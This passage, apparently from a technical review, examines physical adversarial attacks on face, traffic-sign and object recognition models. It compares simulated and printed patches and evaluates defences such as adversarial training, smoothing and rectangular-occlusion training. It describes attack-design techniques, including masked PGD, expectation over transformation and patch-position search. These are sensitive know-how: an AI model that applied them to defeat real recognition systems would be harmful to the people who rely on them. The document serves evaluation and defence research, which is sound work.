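Accuracy also falls with any error, whereas this attacker wanted one particular label. The drop of 58 percentage points may include photographs that the model labeled as someone else, and some that it misclassified only because the patch covered an eye or a mouth. A plain grey square in the same positions would serve as a control and take almost no effort to add to image files.

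Wu and colleagues show their results for frames on undefended models only in graphs, but Sharif and colleagues give exact figures for their own simulated frames. Dodging succeeded every time against all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time against the networks that recognize 10 and 143 people, and in 91.67 percent of attempts against the one that recognizes 2,622. Sharif and colleagues suspect that among so many people, other faces sometimes lie "between" the attacker and the target, so the network classifies the attacker as one of those people instead.

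These models all date from before 2020, but newer designs alone have not solved the problem. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) attacked two vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and let every square influence the others. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. A simulated patch of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3.2 percent of the image, reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 80.5 to 3.6 percent and that of the other model, which uses Meta's DINOv2, from 83.8 to 7.2 percent.

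That patch was less than a third the size of the one that left the face model with 41.21 percent accuracy. The comparison doesn't show that transformers are weaker, though, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels instead of ten, and many of them are easy to confuse. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list the ability to survive printing among their attacker's features, but they report tests only on image files.

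### Which criteria the simulation represents

In these experiments, the mask is a proxy for two of the three criteria. It keeps the change on the object rather than the background, to represent what an attacker could physically build. Its size and shape are meant to keep the change from looking suspicious, since people are used to seeing glasses on faces and stickers on signs. Eykholt and colleagues intended their graffiti-shaped mask to do both.

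Once the mask is fixed, the experiment measures only misclassification. Nobody checks whether a printer can produce the colours inside the frames or whether a person would find those colours odd, so a pattern of bright, random-looking dots counts as a pair of glasses if it has the right outline.

The mask represents what an attacker could build less well when its position is random, because a patch may land half on a cheek and half on the wall behind, where nobody could stick it. Hingun and colleagues list other unrealistic assumptions in earlier simulations, including patches that are always square and upright, and pictures without variation in light or pose. Yuan and Zhang add that a pasted patch can keep facing the viewer when a real one would be slanted, partly hidden or too small to see.

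A drop from 40 correctly classified signs to 10 is still a valid finding about that classifier and those altered files. To use it as evidence about an attack in the street, an evaluator also needs evidence on the other two criteria, which the simulation did not provide.

### Choices that can make a simulation unrepresentative

Researchers who copy a mask from an earlier study may put it in the wrong place. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the position of their stickers affected the attack. They first let the search alter the entire sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few areas, and then placed the mask over those areas. However, they found these areas using their own classifier, and another model may be weak in different areas. The copied mask would then make that model look more robust than it is. Repeating the attack with the mask in several other positions would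 reveal this, because accuracy would fall further in some of them.

Small errors in position can also matter, more for some models than for others. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) reports that, in simulated tests of face patches, rotating the patch by up to 5 degrees lowered the success of dodging by 2.96 percent against FaceNet and by 8.23 percent against ArcFace50. After a shift of 5 pixels, the success rates were 79.24 percent against FaceNet and 53.11 percent against ArcFace50.

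Etim and Szefer reversed the usual procedure by fixing the content, a plain black or white rectangle, and searching for the best position across many sizes. The single black sticker that gave the highest average confidence in a wrong label was 40 percent of the sign's size in one direction and 50 percent in the other, so it covered a fifth of the square around the sign. A sticker that large may simply hide the sign, and human drivers might misread the sign too.

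An attack succeeds more often when it is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. The original stop-sign stickers had a target label, but Wu and colleagues' simulation accepts any wrong one. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) describes a reproduction of the original attack, using photographs of altered signs, that succeeded in 95.56 percent of cases when only the target label counted and in 100 percent when any wrong label did. An untargeted result shows that a car might miss the stop sign, but it doesn't show that the car would read the sign as a speed limit.

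Computing a new pattern for each image lets the search exploit that image's exact light, angle and background, which nobody would know in advance on the street. Brown and colleagues observe that a universal, targeted patch has to be much larger than an untargeted change made for one image at one position. They cite a study in which changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image, 0.1 percent of its area, fooled a classifier on most images.

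Robust accuracy is therefore likely to be lower with a new pattern for each image than with one pattern for all. To measure the difference, researchers can compute a pattern on one set of images and test it on another. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face-recognition systems, separates the choice between one pattern and many from the attacker's goal. The effects of the two are easy to confuse when both change at once. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the patch differs from the frames and stickers in both, so comparing the results does not show which shape is more dangerous.

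Accuracy measured on a small test set is less precise than it looks. With 40 stop signs, each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points. If the images were a random sample of stop-sign pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval around an accuracy of 25 percent would run from about 14 to 40 percent. The fall from 100 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of two or three images between models could easily be.

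Etim and Szefer tested only three pictures, one each of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. Even three successes on three independent images would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent. They also chose each sticker's position by trying it on the same three pictures, so whether it would work on a fourth sign is unknown.

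## How simulated results compare with physical tests

Researchers draw conclusions about physical attacks from simulations, even though simulations leave out printing, lighting and changes of view. Wu and colleagues write that attacks added to image files represent "a somewhat stronger adversarial model" than physical attacks. They therefore treat the accuracy they measure as a "lower bound on robustness to actual physical attacks". If a model labels 90 percent of the attacked files correctly, it should do at least that well against real stickers.

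They call the first claim evident and support it only by noting that real attacks have to print well and work from several viewpoints. *FACESEC*, which two of the same researchers helped to write, explains more generally that simulated attacks have "fewer constraints and larger solution space". Sharif and colleagues used similar reasoning in their 2019 study, where they tested their glasses on image files first because they believed a pattern that failed there would also fail when printed.

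### The argument for a lower bound

Take one test image x with the correct label y. Let S(x) be the set of altered images that the simulated attacker could make from it, and P(x) the set of photographs that a physical attacker could bring about in the same scene. If everything in P(x) is also in S(x), then:

max L(f(x′), y) over x′ in S(x) ≥ max L(f(x′), y) over x′ in P(x)

When the simulated set S(x) contains every image in the physical set P(x), the largest loss over S(x) is at least as high as the largest loss over P(x). A model that labels every image in S(x) correctly also labels every image in P(x) correctly, so its robust accuracy is at least as high against the physical attacker as against the simulated one.

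Suppose an attacker has three sticker patterns for a stop sign, A, B and C, and the printer can reproduce only C. The classifier chooses between "stop" and "yield", so it classifies the sign correctly whenever it gives "stop" a probability above 0.5. The table shows that probability for two invented models.

| Pattern | Printable | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.10 | 0.60 |
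| B | No | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | Yes | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The simulated attacker succeeds against the undefended model with pattern A, but the physical attacker fails, because the printer can make only pattern C. The defended model withstands all three patterns in simulation, so it also withstands pattern C in the physical test.

Suppose the attacker prints pattern C on glossy paper, and the sun's reflection whitens part of the photograph. The defended model gives "stop" a probability of only 0.40 and mislabels the photograph. The worst simulated result was 0.60, so the bound has failed. The simulation contained no images with glare, so P(x) was not inside S(x).

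The evaluator could draw this kind of glare over all three patterns to restore the bound for it. A photograph of a plain glossy sticker would also be useful, because the glare alone may have caused the error.

When the bound holds, it is useful to a defender, because a model that withstands every simulated attack also withstands the real ones. It is less useful to someone judging an attack, because a successful simulated attack may depend on something that nobody can build. In tests on image files, the glasses that Sharif and colleagues designed in 2019 succeeded at every impersonation against two networks that could recognize ten people, and at 88 and 90 percent of impersonations against two that could recognize 143. With printed glasses, the researchers gave up on ten of 22 targets.

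*CAAP* (2026), a study of attacks on palmprint recognition, simulates the effects of printing and photography. The printed patches still caused a high error rate, but impersonating a chosen person was harder. The researchers counted an impersonation as successful if at least one of 20 photographs worked. This measure is generous to the attacker, because a patch with an independent 5 percent chance of working in each photograph would be counted as successful 64 percent of the time.

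### A new pattern for every image

Wu and colleagues computed a new frame or sticker pattern for each image, whereas a physical attacker usually has to use the same object in every photograph. This gives the simulated attacker a second advantage:

average over x of [max over δ of L] ≥ max over δ of [average over x of L]

Suppose pattern A fools a model only when a sign is seen from the left, and pattern B only when it is seen from the right. An attacker who can use a different pattern for each view reduces accuracy across the two views to zero, while one who has to stick a single pattern on the sign reduces it to 50 percent.

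Hingun and colleagues simulated patch attacks on a traffic-sign detector that they had trained to resist patches. The attacks succeeded against 16.0 percent of signs when the researchers computed a new patch for each sign, and against 5.1 percent when they used one patch for all signs of the same type.

The adversarial patch that Wu and colleagues tested lacks this advantage, because the attacker uses one pattern for all images. The simulated attacker is even weaker than a real one in one respect, because the simulation places the patch at random, whereas a person could try several positions and keep the best. Accuracy with random placement is an average over positions, so accuracy could be lower against an attacker who chooses the position.

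### The conditions for the bound

The argument depends on three conditions:

1. The simulated set contains every photograph that the physical attacker could bring about.
2. The search finds the most harmful image in the simulated set.
3. Apart from the attack, photographs taken in use resemble the test images.

A mask cannot meet the containment condition exactly, because it leaves all the pixels outside its edge unchanged, while a real sticker can change them. The sticker can cast a shadow beyond its edge, and a bright one can make the camera darken the whole picture. These effects are probably small for a flat sticker and larger for glasses, which stand away from the face. The bound also does not cover attacks outside the chosen mask, such as a sticker elsewhere on the sign.

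A limit on colour changes can make the set of simulated perturbations much too small, leading an evaluator to greatly overestimate a network's robustness. In one of their 2019 simulations, Sharif and colleagues ran PGD inside the eyeglass frames but let each colour value differ from a solid starting colour by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against one of the ten-person networks, 37 percent of dodging attempts succeeded. Without the limit, every attempt succeeded, and printed glasses later fooled the same network in at least 96 percent of video frames.

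*FACESEC* restricts the attacker when simulating cloth face masks, because coarse fabric cannot hold a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel. The attacker chooses a small grid of colours, which the program enlarges and bends to fit the two sides of the mask. This is more realistic than an unrestricted pattern, but it gives a lower bound on robustness only if a real attacker cannot print anything finer than the grid.

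An imperfect search can make the lower bound on accuracy wrong even if the simulated set is large enough. Suppose the most harmful simulated patterns would reduce accuracy to 25 percent, and the most harmful printable ones to 30 percent. If the evaluator's search finds only patterns that reduce accuracy to 40 percent, the evaluator reports 40 percent as a lower bound, but a real attacker could reduce accuracy to 30 percent.

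PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case, and accuracy under Wu and colleagues' sticker attack was still falling when their longest search ended. A physical attacker usually relies on a similar search with more restrictions, so the attacker would have to search longer or more cleverly than the evaluator to find a stronger attack that the evaluator missed.

The search also has to run on the model under test. Sharif and colleagues computed patterns for glasses to fool one design of face-recognition network, VGG, and tested them on another, OpenFace, and vice versa. The table shows how often patterns computed for one network also let the wearer dodge recognition by the other.

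| Computed for | Tested on | Image files | Photographs of printed glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63.33% | 43.84% |
| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88.33% | 51.78% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10.00% | 27.77% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 11.67% | 19.86% |

In the last two rows, the attack succeeded more often in photographs than on image files. This does not contradict the argument for the bound, because nobody had searched for the patterns that would harm the VGG networks most. The digital and physical tests also used different people. But the results do show that a low success rate for borrowed patterns on image files is not an upper limit on the success rate of the printed versions.

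The bound applies only to scenes like those in the test. The stop-sign model in Wu and colleagues' study labeled all 40 clean test signs correctly, so its errors under attack were due to the stickers. On a road, the same model might misread a distant or blurred sign even without stickers.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against a printed patch in 540 frames taken with a phone. Defences that had worked well on image files generally worked on the printed patch too. But one of them, PAD, fell behind many others because it tended to mistake people for patches, causing detector errors. Its earlier results had not shown how often this would happen in the new scenes.

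### Photographs matched with two kinds of simulation

Yuan and Zhang, who published AdvScene in May 2026, made the most direct comparison of simulated and physical attack success for an image classifier. They ran targeted attacks on a vision transformer in seven real scenes, with about 305 images per scene. Each scene had one object, and the objects were three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder.

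For each scene, the researchers first photographed the clean object from many sides and built a three-dimensional reconstruction using 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs that a program can draw from any camera position. They then computed one patch from a single view of the object, printed it, stuck it on the real object and photographed it from many positions.

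The researchers estimated the camera's position for each photograph and simulated the same view in two ways. The first was a flat overlay, in which a program stretched and rotated the digital patch to fit the view and pasted it onto a picture of the clean reconstruction. In the second, the program built the patch into the reconstruction, using blobs that it kept close to the object's surface, and then drew the whole scene from the estimated camera position.

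The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Flat overlay | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
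| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang measure agreement as 100 percent minus the difference between the simulated and physical success rates. Over all the images, agreement is 93.54 percent for the overlay and 99.30 percent for the reconstruction.

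The overlay's overall figure looks accurate because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The overlay underestimated the printed patch's success rate in six of the eight combinations of distance and angle and overestimated it in the other two. At close range and steep angles, it predicted 59.85 percent, but the printed patch almost never worked. At close range from the front, it predicted 50.02 percent, and the printed patch reached 62.57 percent.

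The mean absolute error across the eight rows is 19.0 percentage points for the overlay and 6.3 for the reconstruction, while the errors in the overall success rates are only 6.5 and 0.7 points. The reconstruction is the better predictor, but the 99.30 percent figure also overstates its accuracy. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated success by 17.5 points from the front and 14.6 from the side. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, and they focus their later analysis on shorter distances.

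Success rates can also match when the results for individual photographs differ. If the printed patch works only in the first of two photographs and the simulated patch works only in the second, both have a success rate of 50 percent, and the measure shows perfect agreement. Yuan and Zhang had matched pairs for every view, so counting the pairs with the same outcome would have been a stricter test.

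The photographs are weaker evidence about the effect of angle itself. At 45 degrees or more, the printed patch succeeded 0.19 percent of the time from under a metre and 66.89 percent from 1 to 3 metres. Angle and distance alone are unlikely to explain this difference. There were only seven objects, so the photographs in the two distance ranges may show mostly different objects and patches.

Yuan and Zhang attribute the overlay's large error at steep angles to the pasted patch always facing the camera. Both simulations used the same clean reconstruction as background, so the difference in their results comes from how they drew the patch.

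### What the overlay's errors mean for the bound

The printed patch succeeded more often than the overlay in six of the eight rows. This alone does not refute the claim by Wu and colleagues that the simulated attacker is stronger, because their claim concerns an attacker who can choose the most harmful content for each image, whereas the overlay reused one fixed patch. An attacker with that choice might have found a different pattern that succeeded more than 62.57 percent of the time from close in front.

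The overlay's low figures poorly predicted what that particular patch would do. Photographs of the patch differed from its simulated images in ways that affected the classifier. This should make evaluators more cautious about assuming that a simulated set contains every relevant photograph, especially if the simulation limits the patch's colours or position.

To test the bound directly, the researchers would take a clean photograph from each camera position and, for each photograph, compute a new pattern inside the area that the printed patch covers, with no limit on its colours. If the model withstood this attack but failed on the matching photograph of the printed patch, that would be a counterexample, provided that the search for the pattern had been thorough.

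### Which design techniques widen the range of working views

After comparing the reconstructions with photographs, Yuan and Zhang used them to study 59 more scenes with everyday objects and 28 more with traffic signs seen from cars. For each scene, they varied nine properties of the view, such as the camera's direction, distance and zoom. They tried 91 values of each property with three random variations, which gave 2,457 views per scene.

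Targeted attacks worked best near the view for which the researchers had computed the patch and succeeded much less often as the camera moved away. Tilting the camera sideways mattered less, since the patch kept its size and shape in the picture. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at some distances and angles. Round and square patches performed similarly.

They then changed the way they computed the patches and tested each version on targeted attacks in the everyday scenes. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes one pattern over many simulated views, was the only technique that substantially widened the range of working views. The ranges they simulated were decisive:

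| EOT setting | Views per step | Largest rotation | Size relative to the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | Unchanged | Almost no success away from the original view |
| Weak | 4 | 5° | 0.95 to 1.05 | Slight improvement |
| Strong | 8 | 20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | Much wider range of working views |
| Very strong | 16 | 30° | 0.6 to 1.4 | No consistent gain over "strong" |

Patches computed with only simulated geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, movement and scaling) did about as well across viewing angles as patches computed with all the simulated changes, though using all the changes helped the patch work over a wider range of distances. Patches computed with only blur, noise and image compression, or with only lower camera resolution, had success rates close to zero in most views.

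Penalties on unprintable colours, abrupt colour changes and large pixel changes had little effect on the range. The first of these, the non-printability score (NPS), is meant to help patches survive printing. The researchers tested these patches only in reconstructed scenes, where no printer could distort the colours, so the NPS could not show much benefit.

The finding about geometry has a similar limitation. The reconstructions varied the camera's position but did not model changes in lighting, shadows or surface reflections. They can show that an attacker needs to prepare for different views, but cannot rule out a need to prepare for different lighting as well.

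### Head pose, printed colours and light in photographs

The 2019 study by Sharif and colleagues provides evidence on some of these missing factors from real photographs. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to all their photographs of people wearing printed glasses. This statistical model estimated how each factor changed the odds that the network mislabeled a photograph when the other factors stayed the same. The factors included the angle of the head, the light level, the pattern's NPS and the type of network.

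For the VGG networks, each degree the wearer looked up, down or to the side multiplied the attack's odds of success by 0.94. At 10 degrees, the odds were about 0.53 times those for a wearer who faced the camera. Sharif and colleagues describe this as "0.53 times less likely to succeed", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If the attack worked 90 percent of the time from in front, turning 10 degrees would lower the odds from 9 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1, and the success rate would fall to about 83 percent.

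For the OpenFace networks, looking up or down had the opposite effect. Each degree multiplied the odds of success by 1.12, so at 10 degrees they were about three times as high. An attack that worked half the time from the front would work about 76 percent of the time at that angle. This may be because the network is already less certain about faces in unusual positions. The glasses remained largely visible at the small angles in these tests, so the result does not extend to a view from the side.

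In the same regression, going from the lowest to the highest NPS in the data multiplied the odds of success by 0.34, which would reduce a 90 percent success rate to about 75 percent. Yuan and Zhang's renderings did not capture this kind of printability effect. However, the glasses with high and low scores also differed in other ways, so the regression does not prove that the colours alone caused the difference.

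Sharif and colleagues used a lamp to vary the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the difference between a dim corridor and a bright shop, and found no statistically significant effect. However, they had designed the glasses for this test to cope with different lighting, by measuring how the printed colours changed with the light and including those changes in the search.

Without this step, the average dodging rate for one wearer fell from 88 to 40 percent. The evidence for that drop is only moderately strong (p = 0.06) and comes from one person and four networks. Still, it suggests that light had no overall effect because of the attacker's preparation, not because printed patterns are generally unaffected by light.

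The study provides little evidence about the effect of distance because the wearers stood a fixed distance from the camera. In the AdvScene photographs, attacks succeeded less often beyond 3 metres than at most shorter distances. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found a similar trend for a printed patch. The detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects, rose from 60 percent at the closest position to 85 percent at 9 metres as the patch lost its effect.

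This is partly because a distant patch covers fewer pixels. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that simulations have a related problem, because resizing the patch to fit each image blends neighbouring pixels and weakens the pattern. Evaluators should therefore check how small the patch becomes in the classifier's input.

### Evidence from object detectors

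Two studies of object detectors raise the question of whether simulations can at least rank attacks and models correctly. Hingun and colleagues compared two simulations of patches on traffic signs. In the simpler one, a program slightly rotated a standard drawing of each sign and pasted it onto street photographs. The other, their REAP benchmark, used 14,651 real signs in photographs and adjusted each patch to the sign's angle and lighting.

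For one detector, Faster R-CNN, a 10-inch (25-centimetre) square patch succeeded against 73.1 percent of the drawn signs and 39.2 percent of the real ones. For a version that the researchers had trained to resist patches, the rates were 43.9 and 5.1 percent. The simpler simulation gave a higher rate in all 18 combinations of detector and patch size.

The size of the gap varied, so no fixed reduction would correct these figures. With a patch of 10 by 20 inches, the simpler simulation gave a higher attack success rate against a detector called YOLOF (91.1 percent) than against Faster R-CNN (88.3 percent). The more realistic simulation reversed the order, with 52.8 percent for YOLOF and 56.1 percent for Faster R-CNN. The types of sign also ranked differently by success rate in the two simulations.

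Lighting mattered more than geometry. Without the lighting adjustment, success rates were 23 percentage points higher for YOLOF and 14 points higher for Faster R-CNN. Yuan and Zhang emphasize geometry, but their reconstructions did not vary the light.

REAP is still a simulation, so it cannot show how often printed patches work. Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch, but used the photographs to check the position and colours of the simulated patch. They did not report whether the detectors made the same errors on the simulated and photographed versions.

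The ranking of attacks changed in a comparison that included printed patches. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with three printed strips around the car, both designed to lower the detector's confidence that a car was present. On image files, the strips lowered it by 85.51 percent on average and the roof patch by 72.59 percent.

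Their physical results come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which had already reported the same reversal, so the two papers provide only one set of physical measurements. With stationary cars in sunlight, the roof patch lowered confidence by 75 percent for a grey car and 72 percent for a white one. The strips lowered it by 57 percent for the grey car and 25 percent for the white one.

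Woo and Lee suggest that the strips need a precise position relative to the car, which is easier to arrange in an image file than on a street. The roof patch moves with the car and stays visible from above. Two cars on one street are not enough to show that roof patches are generally better, but in this case a defender who relied on the digital ranking would have prioritized the attack that was weaker in the physical test.

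## Using simulated attacks to train and test defences

Wu and colleagues simulated frames, stickers and patches to test defences. By 2019, two defences against l_p-bounded attacks, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, had withstood stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues asked whether these defences also work against physically realizable attacks, which change only a small part of the image but can change it by any amount.

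### Defences designed for small changes everywhere

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning. For each batch of training images, projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the most harmful change within the norm limit. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss on the altered images:

minimize over θ: E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε]

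E is the average over the training images. Wu and colleagues set ε to 4 and 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At 16, training made no progress, so they also tried a curriculum that starts with ε at 4 and doubles it after each stage.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every pixel. The defended system makes 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, classifies each one and returns the most common label. A faint adversarial pattern depends on exact pixel values, so the noise tends to disrupt it. The developer also trains the model on noisy images so that it can classify the noisy copies correctly.

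The table shows how the best version of each defence did against the simulated stop-sign stickers.

| Model | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs, 10 attack steps | Stop signs, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.69% | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| Adversarial training | 96.95% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |

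Smoothing did better than adversarial training, but the model still misread more than a third of the stop signs. Its results varied so much that the researchers averaged them over five runs.

Smoothing was a weaker defence than adversarial training against the eyeglass frames. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20 percent even under fairly weak attacks and often fell almost to zero under strong ones. The best adversarial training kept accuracy somewhat higher, though still under 40 percent, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 98.94 percent to below 70 percent.

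A small adversarial patch on a face lowered the accuracy of the defended models more than that of the undefended one. With a patch covering 5 percent of the image, the undefended model labeled 80.69 percent of faces correctly, compared with 61.99 percent for the model defended with smoothing and 48.26 percent for the one defended with adversarial training.

### Why the protection did not carry over

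Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. Training against l_p-bounded attacks may be so hard that the models never become robust to anything, or the models may become robust only to attacks too different from stickers and glasses. To decide between these explanations, the researchers tested the same kinds of models against the l_p-bounded attacks used in training.

The models did much better against PGD attacks. After curriculum training up to a perturbation limit of 8, the face model labeled 69.36 percent of images correctly under a PGD attack with that limit, while the undefended model got none right. For traffic signs, the figures were about 76 and 25 percent. The researchers concluded that the threat models did not match.

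This evidence is good but less clear-cut than it sounds. The sign model trained on attacks up to a limit of 16 scored 54.01 percent under an attack of that strength, not far above its 42.5 percent against stickers. The two tests also used different images, since the l_p-bounded attack covered all types of sign. The difficulty of training matters too, because with a limit of 32 the sign model labeled only 65.63 percent of unaltered signs correctly and misread more than 90 percent of unaltered stop signs.

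The two explanations probably work together. A sticker can change a pixel value by 200, but allowing changes that large in every pixel during training would leave the model almost nothing to learn from. Developers therefore have to set a small limit, so the training attacks don't include changes as large as the sticker's.

### The rectangular occlusion attack

Wu and colleagues kept adversarial training but replaced the attack. In a rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), the attacker places one rectangle of a fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any content. The simulation works as follows:

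1. Place a plain grey rectangle in one corner of the image and record the classifier's loss.
2. Slide the rectangle across the image and record the loss at each stop. The researchers moved it 5 pixels at a time on faces and 2 pixels at a time on signs.
3. Keep the position with the highest loss.
4. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, leaving the rest of the image alone.

Trying a grey rectangle first saves a lot of computing. A 70 by 70 pixel square fits into a face image at 961 such positions. Running 50 steps of PGD at each would take about 48,000 model evaluations, whereas trying a grey square at each and then running PGD once takes about 1,000.

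A faster version first calculates how sensitive the loss is to each pixel. It then adds up the squared sensitivities inside each possible rectangle, shortlists the 30 positions with the highest totals (10 for signs), and tries the grey rectangle only at those positions.

Both versions can miss the worst case, because a computed pattern may do the most harm in a different position from plain grey.

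Defense against occlusion attacks (DOA) is adversarial training with rectangular occlusion attacks (ROAs). The training attacks are untargeted because a defender rarely knows which wrong label an attacker wants.

### What a rectangle can stand in for

Frames, stickers and patches all cover part of an object with foreign content and leave the rest visible. Wu and colleagues treat this as the key feature these attacks share. A model trained to classify images containing an adversarial rectangle presumably learns to use several parts of the image and to give less weight to a strong signal from any one spot, which would also help against attacks of other shapes.

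To test this, the researchers tried three shapes that were not used in training: a group of triangles and a circle, one large triangle, and a heart covering 8 percent of the face. DOA withstood all three well, although they admit that a heart on someone's face would look quite suspicious.

A single rectangle still differs from real attacks in several ways. The stop-sign attack uses a few separate stickers, and the glasses attack covers a small area spread across both eyes and the nose. The rectangle can also land partly on the background, as the randomly placed patch can. *RADAP* (2023), a defence for face recognition, trains with more varied shapes because random rectangles are too uniform to represent the patches attackers use.

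### How well the defence worked

The rectangles covered about 5 percent of each sign image and 10 percent of each face image. After 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, the best DOA model still labeled 90.5 percent of the stop signs correctly, while the smoothing model labeled 62.5 percent correctly.

It also recognized every unaltered stop sign, but its accuracy on all types of unaltered sign was 92.51 percent, compared with 98.69 percent for the undefended model. The faster version scored 95.82 percent on all signs and 84 percent against the stickers. In their main text, Wu and colleagues mention robust accuracy above 90 percent and accuracy of about 95 percent on all signs, but these figures come from different models.

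The 90.5 percent is also the best result from 16 versions of the defence, which varied the rectangle's shape, the position search and the number of PGD steps. Robust accuracy ranged from 71 to 90.5 percent, with a mean of 81.5. More PGD steps in training did not consistently help. With only 40 stop signs in the test, part of the best version's lead may be luck. But even the worst version beat smoothing, so the advantage of training on rectangles does not depend on picking the best version.

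DOA did little against the attacks that the older defences were built for. When PGD could change each pixel value by at most 4, it reduced the accuracy of the DOA face models to between 0.43 and 3.40 percent, about as low as the undefended model's 1.70 percent. Wu and colleagues describe DOA as largely unhelpful here, which slightly understates its effect on the sign models. At the same limit, those scored 77 to 80 percent, compared with 62 percent without a defence.

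### When the patch outgrows the rectangle

In the patch test on faces, the attacker's patch covers a larger area than the defender planned for. Both DOA models in the table trained on rectangles covering about 10 percent of the image.

| Patch size | Undefended | Adversarial training | Smoothing | DOA, 100 × 50 rectangle | DOA, 70 × 70 rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 61.99% | 98.72% | 98.37% |
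| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 36.26% | 97.83% | 97.29% |
| 15% | 19.41% | 28.85% | 33.80% | 97.18% | 96.53% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 24.68% | 81.24% | 63.23% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 16.02% | 24.19% | 44.14% |

DOA remained effective against patches 1.5 times the size of its training rectangles. Accuracy fell sharply with larger patches, in one case from 81.24 to 24.19 percent as the patch grew from 20 to 25 percent of the image. The results for patches covering up to 15 percent of the image show no sign of this drop.

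The version that does best at one size may not do best at the next. At a size of 20 percent, a model trained on 70 by 70 squares with the faster search scored highest, at 92.19 percent. At 25 percent, it scored 31.34 percent, while the model trained with the full search scored 44.14 percent. An evaluator therefore has to test sizes beyond the assumed one, in small steps, until the defence fails.

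Part of the collapse may occur because a square covering a quarter of the picture can hide most of a face, whatever its computed pattern. Wu and colleagues show examples of training images in which rectangles covered the eyes or upper lip, making the face "more challenging to recognize even to a human observer". No defence can recover a feature that the attacker has completely hidden, so robust accuracy has an upper limit that depends on the object. Testing people on the same covered faces would show roughly where that limit is.

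Signs are an extreme case, since hiding two digits removes all the information that separates one speed limit from another.

### Later tests and stronger attacks

Two of the same researchers tested DOA again in *FACESEC* and found that it failed against a patterned cloth face mask. A face mask probably covers far more of the face than a 10 percent rectangle, so the failure is consistent with the patch results. The mask also shows that an ordinary object can exceed the assumed size without looking suspicious, at least where people wear masks.

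In *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022) used ROA alongside l_p-bounded attacks to test a defence for classifiers that may be shown kinds of object they were not trained on.

The obvious way to attack DOA is to search for the position where the model is most vulnerable. The original tests used fixed or random positions, so the attacker computed the content on the defended model but did not optimize where to place it. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) lets the attack adjust position along with content, in both training and tests, so that it concentrates on vulnerable places.

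Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, found that harmful patch positions are distributed similarly across different models. An attacker could therefore search for promising positions on their own model and need fewer attempts on the real system. The researchers also trained a defence on varied samples of harmful positions.

Trying every position for every training image is too slow. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) therefore tests whether a random position at each training step is enough, and compares this with the search by Wu and colleagues. Computing time matters much less in a final test, because the evaluator attacks each image only once. A defence trained on random positions should still be tested against an attacker who chooses the position.

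### Masking the patch before classifying

Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, because a model that withstands every attack its developers try may still fail against another. Wu and colleagues left open whether anyone could certify robustness to adversarial rectangles, which means proving that no content in the rectangle can change the label.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this for an attacker who places one square patch anywhere in the image. The defence works with any classifier and covers parts of the image with masks. These masks hide pixels from the classifier, rather than marking where the attacker may make changes.

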